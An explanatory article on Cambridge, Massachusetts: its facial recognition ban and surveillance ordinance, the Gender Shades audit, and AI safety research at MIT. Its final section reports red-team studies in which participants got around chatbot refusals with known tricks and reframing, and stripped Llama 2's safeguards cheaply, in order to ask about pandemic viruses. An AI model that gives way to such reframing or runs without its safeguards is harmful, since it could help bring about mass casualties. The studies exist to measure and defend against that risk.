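# Cambridge, Massachusetts: its facial recognition ban, AI research and AI safety community

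## What made Cambridge a center of AI, and what did its researchers find about facial analysis?

Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a city of about 118,000 people across the Charles River from Boston. It is home to Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In January 2020 the city council banned city departments from using facial recognition, two years after an MIT study showed that commercial facial analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The city also has a community of students, researchers and nonprofits concerned with AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including catastrophic harm.

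Voters elect nine councillors from the city at large every two years. The councillors choose one of their members as mayor, who chairs their meetings but has no veto. The council appoints a city manager, who runs the departments, including the police. The charter text in the Massachusetts Legislature's *House Docket, No. 4734* (2025) gives all legislative power to the council and all administration to the manager's branch. This split matters for surveillance because the council writes the rules while the manager's departments buy and use the tools. Voters accepted that charter in November 2025 by 18,414 to 5,899, according to the City of Cambridge's *2025 Municipal Election Official Results* (2025). It replaced a charter from 1940 but kept the same form of government. *Ballot Question Ratifying Updated Cambridge Charter Passes* (Boehmer and Reardon, 2025) reported that a review committee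 had met for 18 months without agreeing on whether the city should have such a strong manager, and that the council left the question for later.

AI research in the city goes back to 1959, when Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy started a group at MIT. A ranking for 2015 to 2019, cited by Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), put Harvard first and MIT third among academic institutions for their share of articles on AI. Kendall Square, beside MIT's campus, is a district of laboratories and offices better known for biotechnology. Google and Microsoft opened offices there, IBM and MIT set up a joint AI laboratory in 2017, and startups such as Liquid AI have come out of MIT's laboratories.

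Facial recognition software matches a face in an image to a known person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Facial analysis software guesses an attribute, such as gender or age, without identifying the person, as when a shop display counts how many women walk past. Cambridge's ban concerns recognition, while the MIT study tested analysis, and much of the argument over the study is about this difference.

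People who study AI also differ in which harms they worry about. Some focus on harm that AI does now, such as a wrongful arrest after a bad face match or a biased score in a bail hearing. Others focus on catastrophe, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes human control. In Cambridge the two groups work close to each other. The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for the study of the internet and society, became known in AI for its work on present harms. Its guide for students, *Get Involved @ BKC* (2025), also lists a student team that works on catastrophic risk. The guide announces research on the tensions between "accelerationist, safetyist, and skeptic" communities as well.

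### Gender Shades

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. They ran photographs through the products and counted the errors for each group of people, without special access to the products or their code.

They first needed a new set of faces, because two existing benchmarks consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin, and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a benchmark for gender classification, 86.2% had lighter skin. So they collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Politicians are public figures, and their governments post their pictures under permissive licenses. These six parliaments also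 had many women, and the countries' populations are near opposite ends of the world's range of skin color.

Buolamwini and Gebru then labeled each face by skin type and gender. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories change between countries and over time, and because people within one category can look very different. They classified skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point classification dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each face. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. For gender, they used the person's name, title and photograph, with only two categories because the products offered only two.

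They ran the tests in April and May 2017 on software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. These were the error rates:

| Group | Share of the faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
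| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The paper defines its error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which would ordinarily mean, for example, the share of faces labeled female that belonged to men. But averaging the paper's rates for women and men, weighted by the number of each, gives almost exactly each vendor's overall error rate, as it would if the rates were the share of each group that the software got wrong. The paper also discusses them in that sense.

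Microsoft's software labeled 93.7% of the 1,270 faces correctly, but most of its errors were on darker-skinned women. It mislabeled about 56 of the roughly 271 darker-skinned women, compared with about 19 of 318 darker-skinned men, 5 of 296 lighter-skinned women, and none of 385 lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women therefore accounted for 70% of the errors, though they were only about a fifth of the set. If the set had had the same mix of faces as IJB-A, an older benchmark with only 4.4% darker-skinned women, the same error rates would have given an overall accuracy of nearly 98%, so a vendor who tested only on IJB-A would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

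Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether photo quality could explain the errors, because nearly all the darker-skinned people in the set were in African parliaments and nearly all the lighter-skinned ones were in European parliaments, whose portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform. They looked at the South African pictures alone, which had consistent lighting and pose and included people of both groups. The pattern held, with error rates for darker-skinned women of 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1% for Microsoft, Face++ and IBM. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on the other South Africans. The check is useful, but only 91 of the 437 South African members had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru were also cautious about the cause, since darker skin may go along with facial shapes, or with ways of presenting oneself as a man or a woman, that were rare in the vendors' training data, which the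 vendors did not describe.

IBM's product returned a confidence score with each label, while Microsoft's and Face++'s returned only "male" or "female". IBM's scores were near 1 for lighter-skinned people but as low as about 0.75 for darker-skinned women, so customers who checked them would have had some warning of possible errors.

### The vendors' response, and the question of identification

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' products on the same set of faces. All three companies had released updates within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The new audit also covered two companies that the first had left out. Amazon's product had an error rate of 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women. For Kairos, a smaller firm, the rates were 6.60%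 and 22.50%.

Raji and Buolamwini took this as evidence that publicly naming companies makes them act. That seems likely, since the named companies improved most where they had been criticized most, while two companies that had not been named, Amazon and Kairos, still had the old problem. But the comparison doesn't prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so their rate of improvement is unknown. The faces in the test were also publicly available by then, so the better scores may partly reflect preparation for the test.

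A more basic objection is that none of this software identifies anybody. Police searching for a suspect want a name, and a program that mistakes a woman for a man might still match her to her driver's license. Gender Shades did not settle whether identification software has similar problems, and it called for the same kind of test on software for detecting, verifying and identifying faces.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, was running such tests and published its report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), in December 2019. NIST looked for demographic differentials, meaning differences between groups in how well a program matches two images of the same person. Most of the programs had one, according to the agency's announcement, reprinted in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates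 Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). NIST's own bulletin said that accuracy varied widely by age, by sex, and by race or country of birth. Gender classification and identification are separate tasks, as the objection says, but NIST found that accuracy differed between groups in identification too.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the program, a point the industry emphasized. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, cited an analysis of the same data by Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who concluded that the best algorithms were neither racist nor sexist. This is compatible with NIST's finding about the majority of algorithms. A city would therefore need to know which program its police would buy and whether anyone would test it on local faces and cameras. The 2019 results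 cover only the software of that year, so they can't establish whether a product on sale in 2026 is biased. Accuracy is also only part of the case against government use, since a program that made no mistakes would be more effective for tracking people.

Buolamwini continued this work through the Algorithmic Justice League, which she founded to campaign against harm and bias in AI. The organization combines research with policy work, education and art exhibitions. It publishes papers on its site, including a proposal by Erik Learned-Miller, Buolamwini and two colleagues for a federal office that would sort facial recognition technologies into categories. The office would be modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices. The proposal is much more permissive than a ban because it would allow some uses under supervision, and it would need an agency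 with enough staff to supervise them.

### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

The Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center also housed a fund for research on AI ethics, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which they started in 2017. The Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the Hewlett Foundation, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Jim Pallotta together gave $27 million, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*. Etulain and colleagues put the total at $26 million and do not mention Pallotta, which may account for the difference. Hoffman and Luminate, a foundation from the Omidyar group, gave $10 million each.

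The Initiative had paid out $23.3 million to 39 grantees by the time it ended in 2022. About 62% went to the two founding centers, with $8.3 million for Berkman Klein and $6.2 million for the Media Lab. On its website, *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, it described its focus as "near-term" uses of AI in courts and public administration, in news and social media, and in machines such as self-driving cars. The Media Lab's Moral Machine, for example, collected people's views on the choices a self-driving car should make in an accident. Berkman Klein ran a forum that taught officials from the offices of 36 state attorneys general about privacy, cybersecurity and AI. A grant of $166,714 helped a small workshop on fairness in machine learning become a separate conference, which published Gender Shades.

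The effect of this work is hard to judge. A quarter of the grantees linked a specific change in policy or company practice to their work, but these claims were mostly self-reported. Only 8 of the 37 grantees who received the evaluators' survey answered it, though the evaluators also held 30 interviews. Etulain and colleagues found that the two centers had not built a lasting collaboration with each other or among the other grantees.

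Rodrigo Ochigame's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published in The Intercept in 2019, had by then made a much harsher charge, that university programs on "fairness" and "bias" gave companies a respectable alternative to the legal restrictions they wanted to avoid. Ochigame had worked for 14 months as a graduate student researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, the Media Lab director who resigned that year over financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ochigame argued that a government can leave a technology to companies' voluntary principles, require technical fixes that cost them little, or restrict it by law. The leading example was facial recognition. While Somerville, Cambridge's neighbor, and three cities in California banned its use, Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law with tests for bias.

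Ochigame's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, a group that five large technology companies had founded and the Media Lab had joined. In late 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted a statement for California's judicial authorities on software that scores defendants before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use such software, and they thought the draft treated the issue as a technical problem that better data could fix. They urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito complained privately to a hedge fund billionaire that the group would "water down" what the lab said, but the lab remained a member. Ito did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment.

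Ochigame's account of the Partnership is persuasive because it quotes the emails, but it fits the Initiative's spending less well. The two centers helped write a letter urging the Massachusetts legislature to look harder at pretrial scoring, and they reported that the legislature changed its bill accordingly. The Initiative also gave $500,000 to the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which was campaigning for the kind of legal restriction that companies opposed. The ACLU told Etulain and colleagues that the grant let it hire a policy counsel, Emiliano Falcon-Morano, and helped it "fight and win seven local bans on face surveillance" in the state. A fund created to prevent bans is unlikely to have supported that campaign, though the grant was only about 2% of the Initiative's money. The evaluation does not name the seven cities and towns, so it is only a reasonable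 guess that the grant contributed to Cambridge's ban.

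## What does the city's surveillance law forbid and require, and how has it worked?

Cambridge's ban on facial recognition is an amendment to a broader law, the Surveillance Technology Ordinance, which the council passed unanimously on December 10, 2018. The ordinance lets city departments use a surveillance tool if the council approves it, but the ban removed that option for facial recognition.

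In 2009 the US Department of Homeland Security put eight cameras on Cambridge streets, but after a public outcry nobody ever turned them on, according to The Appeal's *Cambridge Asserts Community Control over Surveillance Technology*. The ACLU of Massachusetts later spent two years working on the ordinance with the city, as part of a national campaign for local control of police surveillance. The police commissioner and the city manager both supported the ordinance in statements that the ACLU of Massachusetts published. The council made a few small changes on the night of the vote, and the law took effect nine months later, according to Crockford's *Cambridge City Council passes surveillance oversight ordinance in unanimous vote* (2018).

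### How the ordinance works

The April draft of the City of Cambridge's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2018) defines surveillance as observing or analyzing what identifiable people do, in a way likely to raise concerns about civil liberties, free speech, racial equity or social justice. It defines surveillance technology as any device or software that can collect or analyze information about a particular person or group. Its examples include license plate readers, gunshot detectors, body cameras, facial recognition and software that predicts crime. The draft exempts cameras in police cars, traffic cameras, and cameras that only guard city buildings or cash desks. The council changed the text before passing it, so details may differ, but the ACLU's summary of the final law lists many of the same tools.

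A department that wants a new tool, or a new use for an old one, first writes a Surveillance Technology Impact Report. On the form, which is attached to the City of Cambridge's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2019), the department describes how the tool works, its purpose, where and when it will be used, how it affects privacy, and what it costs. The public can read the report before the council votes. The draft required approval even to apply for a grant, and federal grants pay for much of the surveillance equipment that cities use.

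The council also has to approve a use policy, which sets out what a tool is for, who can see its data and how long the city keeps the data. One general policy covers all departments, and any tool it doesn't cover needs its own policy. The version the manager submitted in November 2019 is quite permissive. It lists 13 purposes for departments other than the police, including catching offenders, preventing waste and "enforcing obligations to the City", and adds that others may be acceptable.

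The police have several exceptions. In an emergency, they can use a new tool without approval but must report it to the council within 90 days after the emergency ends. The draft defines an emergency as a good-faith belief that there is a danger of death, injury or serious damage to property. The commissioner can also withhold details of surveillance under a warrant for as long as releasing them would endanger public safety. The broadest exception is probably the one that lets the police obtain surveillance data from outside organizations, or share their own, without asking the council first. This gives the council much less control over where the data go than over which tools the police own.

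The city manager gives the council an Annual Surveillance Report by March 1 each year. Departments must list the tools they used, any outside bodies that received data, complaints, violations, costs, and whether any community was disproportionately affected. The form includes a hypothetical example in which license plate readers led to 1,000 stops, 400 of them of African American drivers, and the department had to change its patrols. Departments must also say whether each tool worked, which is a weakness because the police are evaluating tools they asked for. Councillors can question them at a public hearing. City of Cambridge's *The Public Safety Committee* (2026) announced one such hearing for May 20, 2026.

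The council's options after a bad report are less clear. Under the draft, it could recommend changes to the use policy or ask the manager to report back, but it had no explicit power to end a tool's use. If rejecting part of a policy would unlawfully obstruct police investigations, the council could only "receive and discuss" that part. The ACLU of Massachusetts objected that no other city's ordinance had such language. The wording came from Santa Clara County, California, where the sheriff and district attorney are elected, unlike the Cambridge police commissioner. In practice, the council has ended the use of tools through policy orders, which ask the city manager to act.

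The draft left enforcement to the city manager alone, who also runs the departments that might break the law. The final law is stronger. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, has a table of local laws that lists a private right of action for Cambridge, meaning people can sue over violations. The table also lists a suppression remedy, which keeps illegally obtained evidence out of court, for Somerville and Lawrence but not for Cambridge.

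### The ban on facial recognition

Mayor Marc McGovern and councillors Craig Kelley and Sumbul Siddiqui proposed the ban on July 30, 2019. City departments already needed the council's approval to use facial recognition. In their resolution, which the Tenth Amendment Center (2019) quoted, the sponsors acknowledged this "existing check" but argued that the technology posed unique threats to civil rights and civil liberties. They also argued that it could discriminate against women and people of color and discourage people from speaking freely, according to Gizmodo's *Another U.S. City Moves to Ban Face Recognition*. The council passed the ban 9-0 on January 13, 2020.

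City departments may not use facial recognition or information obtained from it, according to The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper. Without the rule on information, the police could ask another agency to run a search for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, posted the proposed amendment, *Amend Chapter 2.128 Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2019), whose heading covers acquiring the technology as well as using it.

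The ban applies to departments that "intentionally" use the software or its results, according to Boston.com's *Cambridge becomes the largest Massachusetts city to ban facial recognition* (2020). This suggests that an officer who receives a match without asking for it has not broken the law. What the officer may then do with the match is a separate question. EFF has argued that the most effective bans define the technology broadly, let any community member sue, and limit the use of information a city obtains by accident.

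Supporters of the ban argued partly that the software makes too many mistakes. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Cambridge to take up face surveillance ban* cited MIT research that found error rates of up to 35% for Black women. That figure matches Gender Shades, which did not test identification, so NIST's report, published a month before the vote, was better evidence. But inaccuracy is a reason to wait for better software, so a vendor with a very accurate product could reasonably ask the city to reconsider. GBH (2020), Boston's public broadcaster, reported that McGovern himself said Cambridge should hold off until surveillance could be proven safe.

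McGovern's examples, though, were mostly of software that had worked. He cited the Chinese government's use of facial recognition against protesters in Hong Kong, and officials in Florida who shared driver's license photos with the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). He also cited Baltimore police, who used it to identify and arrest people at protests over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man fatally injured in police custody. A more accurate program would have found more of the protesters. The ACLU made the same point when it said that people can't leave their faces at home. This argument becomes stronger as the software improves.

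Some law enforcement officials replied that the technology has legitimate uses. The danger of mass tracking is a much better argument against scanning crowds than against a single search that a judge has approved, such as looking up one photograph after a robbery. Supporters of a complete ban doubt that the police would keep to such searches, since the same software can do both. EFF calls the harms "inseparable" from city use. The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns to limit federal power, adds that data a city never collects can't end up in a federal database. The disagreement is mostly about how far to trust police and courts to enforce a limit, so more accurate software would not settle it.

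### State law and private use

Massachusetts regulates police use of facial recognition under a police reform law that Governor Charlie Baker signed in December 2020. Local police can ask the State Police, the FBI or the Registry of Motor Vehicles, which holds driver's license photos, to run a search. They usually need a court order, and to get one they must show that the search is relevant to a criminal investigation, which is easier than showing the probable cause needed for a search warrant. The law makes an exception for emergencies and requires agencies to keep records of their searches.

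The state law also created a commission to study facial recognition. In March 2022 the commission recommended stricter rules, including a warrant requirement, a central role for the State Police, a ban on live tracking, and notice to defendants. Legislators filed bills to enact these recommendations, but none had passed by the end of 2025. Cities could still adopt stricter rules, and Worcester became the eighth municipality in the state with a ban, by the ACLU of Massachusetts's count. Cambridge's rule is stricter than the state's because it covers both searches and their results, no matter who runs the search.

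State troopers, federal agents, universities, shops and private individuals can still use facial recognition in Cambridge. In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed how easy it had become for individuals to do so. They streamed video to Instagram from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which look ordinary but contain a camera. Their program picked out faces from the stream and ran them through PimEyes, a public search engine that finds other photographs of the same face. It then used a language model to infer a name from the web pages where those photographs appeared, and looked up details such as a home address on people-search sites. The students tried it on strangers. They did not release their code, but they published instructions for removing oneself from the search services.

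The city's ban doesn't restrict this kind of use. Even if any student can do what the police can't, there is still good reason to restrict the police first, because they can stop and arrest people and have access to driver's license photos and criminal records.

### Flock's license plate readers

The council's decisions on license plate readers tested the 2018 approval process. In February 2025 the police asked for cameras that would photograph passing cars and store their plate numbers. Nearly 30 residents objected, many worried that the data could reach the federal government. The council approved roughly 15 to 20 cameras by 6 votes to 3, The Harvard Crimson reported. The supplier was Flock Safety, whose customers can search records that other customers choose to share.

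The city had 16 cameras when the council voted in October 2025 to pause their use. Flock then installed two cameras without the city's knowledge, and the city ended the contract in December.

The approval process gave the council the information it needed. Residents raised data sharing before the vote, and the council reversed itself eight months later. The ordinance was less useful against Flock, the company, because it regulates city departments. The city's main remedy was to end the contract.

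### ShotSpotter

ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses acoustic sensors to detect loud sounds that may be gunfire and alert the police. Cambridge has had it since June 2014, more than four years before the ordinance. The sensors are always on and can pick up conversations. Boston's emergency management office holds the contract, and federal grant money pays for it. The city solicitor told councillors that SoundThinking owns the data and Cambridge only licenses it, according to Cambridge Day (2026), a local news site. The acting police commissioner, Pauline Wells, said that ICE had never requested ShotSpotter data from the police or the company, and that the police would not share any.

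On May 18, 2026, the council voted 5-2, with two members voting "present", to ask the city manager to have the sensors turned off and removed within 90 days. A week earlier, a shooting on Memorial Drive had put a gunman and two victims in the hospital. Both Wells and the manager, Yi-An Huang, wanted to keep the system.

The police argued that ShotSpotter alerts them to gunfire within seconds, even when nobody calls 911 (GBH, 2026). They said it had helped them respond to 11 unreported incidents of gunfire in 10 years, according to Ground News' *Cambridge City Council Votes to End Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2026). That is about one a year, which could still be worthwhile if one of those alerts saved a life, but the number alone doesn't show that any did.

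Cambridge Day found that Wells's examples were weak. She cited a man officers found with a gunshot wound on Harvard Street in July 2024, although nobody had called 911. But the police report showed that a patrol unit had also heard the shots and was on its way. She also cited the Memorial Drive shooting, which was outside the sensors' range.

The police put the false positive rate at 65% over the system's time in Cambridge, or nearly two false alerts for every real one. This number is uncertain, because officers who find no shell casings or witnesses can't always tell whether someone fired a gun. Huang argued that the system didn't always have to be accurate to be effective. That is reasonable if a false alert only wastes a few minutes of an officer's time. Residents at the meeting thought false alerts could do more harm, because armed officers arrive expecting a gunman and may react badly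 to anyone they find.

About 30 people spoke at the meeting, all against ShotSpotter. Some played recordings from residents who were afraid to come in person, including people from households where someone could face deportation. The Black Response, a Cambridge group led by immigrants and Black and brown residents, had campaigned against the system for two years, as it wrote in BINJ's *The Black Response On The Matter Of ShotSpotter In Cambridge* (2026). Alex Marthews of Digital Fourth, a civil liberties group, said nobody had ever shown that ShotSpotter reduces gun violence.

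McGovern voted to end ShotSpotter, though he doubted both that it was listening to people at their kitchen tables and that the city would be less safe without it. He worried about the data being outside the city's control under the current federal administration. There was no evidence that SoundThinking had given data to the federal government, though the government had bought location data from other companies. Councillor E. Denise Simmons proposed changing the contract to restrict what SoundThinking could do with the data, but the motion failed 5-4. Her proposal addressed McGovern's concern more directly than ending ShotSpotter did, although Cambridge might have struggled to change a contract that was formally Boston's.

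On July 4 someone shot and killed Xavier Bautista, a 32-year-old employee of the city's Public Works Department. At a special meeting on July 23, some residents asked for ShotSpotter back, and one complained that the council had removed it without a replacement, Cambridge Day (2026) reported. On August 3 the council voted to restore it for 90 days while the city collected more information and heard from residents, according to Boston 25 News (2026). The 90 days ran from the vote, even though the system was not yet working again, Cambridge Day (2026) noted. The killing made the council's earlier decision much harder to defend politically. But the sensors detect a shot only after someone has fired it, so at best they bring help sooner, and the killing was not in itself evidence that they prevent deaths.

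### The Civic Assembly

The council also created a Civic Assembly, a group of residents chosen by lottery to study surveillance technology and advise the council. The city mailed invitations to 15,000 households, and about 3% responded. It drew 40 members from more than 400 volunteers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge Selects 40 Residents for Surveillance Tech Assembly Through Lottery* (2026). Cambridge Day (2026) reported that members each receive $1,000 for attending four all-day sessions and that the city offers child care, transport and interpretation. This support should make it easier for people with little money or time to take part. Still, a group drawn only from volunteers can't fully represent the households that didn't respond.

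At the assembly's second meeting, on November 7, the police also presented options for 10, 15 or 25 new cameras in public parks, at about $11,800 each and partly paid for by a Homeland Security grant. They would base the number of cameras on how often people had called the police to each place in the past two years. The busiest, Pigeon Park, had 370 calls. One member said that cameras made her feel safe when walking at night, while another asked about better lighting and more people monitoring the parks, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge Surveillance Technology Resident Assembly Weighs ShotSpotter, Security Cameras in Second Meeting* (2026). The number of calls is a rough guide at best, since it is weak evidence of how many of those problems a camera would prevent or help solve.

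The Harvard Crimson's editorial board argued in *Forty More Voices Won't Make Cambridge Safer* (2026) that the citizens' assembly was unnecessary. It said that voters choose councillors to consult experts and make such judgments, and that ShotSpotter's limited privacy risks didn't justify handing their work to an assembly. The board has a point, because voters can remove councillors but not assembly members. But the assembly only advises, and the council still makes the final decisions (City of Cambridge, 2026). The council had also reversed itself within 11 weeks, so it had some reason to want advice from people who had spent 28 hours on the subject.

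In the third session, members discussed what limits they might want on gunshot detection and cameras (Petersen, *In third meeting, surveillance tech civic assembly talks preferences*, 2026). The city scheduled the last session for December 5, 2026, when members were to vote on draft recommendations about gunshot detection and overnight video surveillance in parks (City of Cambridge, *Cambridge Civic Assembly to Finalize Recommendations for City Council in Last Session*, 2026). The council was due to receive the recommendations later in December and then decide whether to keep ShotSpotter.

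## What do MIT and Harvard researchers study about AI's risks and regulation?

Since Gender Shades, researchers at MIT and Harvard have studied many AI risks besides biased software. Some try to make AI systems do what people intend, or to find out what happens inside them. Others test whether chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon, and still others advise governments on regulation.

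### Alignment and interpretability at MIT

Computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. This problem, called AI alignment, is hard partly because people can rarely write down everything they want. A system told to maximize clicks, for example, may learn to show people things that make them angry. In earlier work at Berkeley, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both try to maximize the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. His MIT group also studies how training on human ratings can go wrong, for instance when raters approve an answer that only looks right.

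MIT physicist Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. He leads a group that works on interpretability, which means explaining what happens inside a neural network. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts this list into a much longer one made almost entirely of zeros. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry stands for a concept a person would recognize, such as a living room.

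If sparse autoencoders find the concepts that a model uses, they should make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations and answer a yes-or-no question about the text. They collected 113 such questions, including whether a headline ran on the front page and whether a sentence is grammatical. For each question, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 autoencoder entries whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" texts. They compared these probes with ones that applied five standard methods directly to the activations. The simplest method, logistic regression, takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability.

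To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on one set of examples, and then scores it on new ones. They did this with and without the autoencoder probes. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

With plenty of data, the imagined researcher chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and the average score fell slightly. The autoencoders also didn't meaningfully improve results when there were few examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. The researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression on training data with wrong labels, and it had no advantage there either. It often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One autoencoder entry had a nearly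 perfect score of 0.99 for detecting the phrase "living room" in English, but only 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French.

An earlier study had found a slight advantage for autoencoders, but it used only one dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that its ordinary probes were too weak. When the autoencoder probes could use the whole text instead of only its last word or word fragment, they beat the ordinary probes on 19.6% of a sample of 60 questions. That figure dropped to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way to use the whole text.

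This is strong evidence against one practical use of sparse autoencoders, at least on the two fairly small open models in the study. It is less informative about their use for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for, since a probe can only be trained on a concept someone has already chosen. The autoencoders also had one success, on sentences that a standard grammar dataset had labeled wrongly, where a single autoencoder entry was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

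### The AI Risk Repository

MIT FutureTech, a group that studies progress in computing, runs the AI Risk Repository with researchers at the University of Queensland in Australia. The repository is a public database of AI risks listed in other people's reports and papers. Its creators wanted a common vocabulary because the same word can describe different problems. "Privacy", for instance, may refer to a model that leaks its training data or to government surveillance.

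*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. The researchers' search found 17,288 documents. Software that learned from their choices put the most promising ones first, and they stopped after 7,945, when further reading was unlikely to find much. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. They have since added 31 more that experts suggested. They copy each risk from its source, in the original words as far as possible.

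It then sorts the risks by cause and by type of harm. The causes are classified by whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm, whether it does so on purpose, and whether this happens before or after the system's release. The types of harm are grouped into seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains. The errors reported in Gender Shades would come under "unequal performance across groups", while a biological weapon made with a chatbot's help would come under malicious use.

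The March 2026 version of the paper lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The first release in August 2024 had about 770 risks from 43 documents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The totals count entries in other people's lists, and the same danger can appear many times, so the growth doesn't mean that AI has become more dangerous. The team also found that 87 of the entries didn't fit its definition of a risk. The database doesn't estimate how likely or severe any of the risks are.

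The AI Risk Repository is more useful for finding gaps. The average document in it covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains. Just 7% of the documents covered risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and 3% covered the welfare of AI systems. About 62% of the risks arise after a system's release and 13% before it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that no outside group has yet tested whether other people would sort the risks the same way.

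The team has since applied its categories to regulation. With Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, it sorted more than 1,000 laws and other governance documents by the risks, industries and stages of development they cover, according to the center's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). Several of the project's collaborators are research fellows at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a local AI safety nonprofit, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

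### Chatbots and biological weapons

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, works on preventing deliberate pandemics, both there and with SecureBio, a Cambridge nonprofit. Much of virology is dual-use research, meaning that its results can help or harm. For example, a method for studying a virus may help someone develop a vaccine or plan an attack.

In 2023 Esvelt's course at MIT gave three groups, each of three or four people without scientific training, an hour to see whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) reported in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* that the chatbots named four potential pandemic viruses and explained in general how someone might obtain them. Two groups used known tricks to get around occasional refusals. The third presented its questions as concern about laboratory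 accidents and met no refusals. Soice and colleagues also said that the chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert to reliably cause a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one. They described the work as a classroom exercise, without the detailed records of a proper experiment.

A second study dealt with model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it privately and change it. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) had 17 people question the ordinary version of Meta's Llama 2, whose weights are public, and a version retrained to remove its safeguards. The participants posed as terrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus, which would probably not cause a pandemic today because people have immunity to related strains.

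The ordinary version refused almost every openly malicious request, and the altered one nearly always tried to help. Nobody gathered all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, though one person came very close. Removing the safeguards cost about $200, compared with an estimated $5 million to train the original model. Gopal and colleagues concluded that even perfect safeguards would not protect a more capable model once its weights were public.

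The study is good evidence that safeguards are easy to remove. But participants in both studies could also search the web, and neither study had a comparison group limited to ordinary web search, so neither can show how much the chatbots added. Gopal and colleagues said that published sources already contained enough information to work out several ways of getting the virus.

In 2025 SecureBio and its coauthors released the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Each question comes with several statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.2%, even with 15 to 30 minutes per question and web access. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. Companies still use the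 test. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranked a new model called Beam among the best on the questions that don't need images. It cautions that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out an attack.

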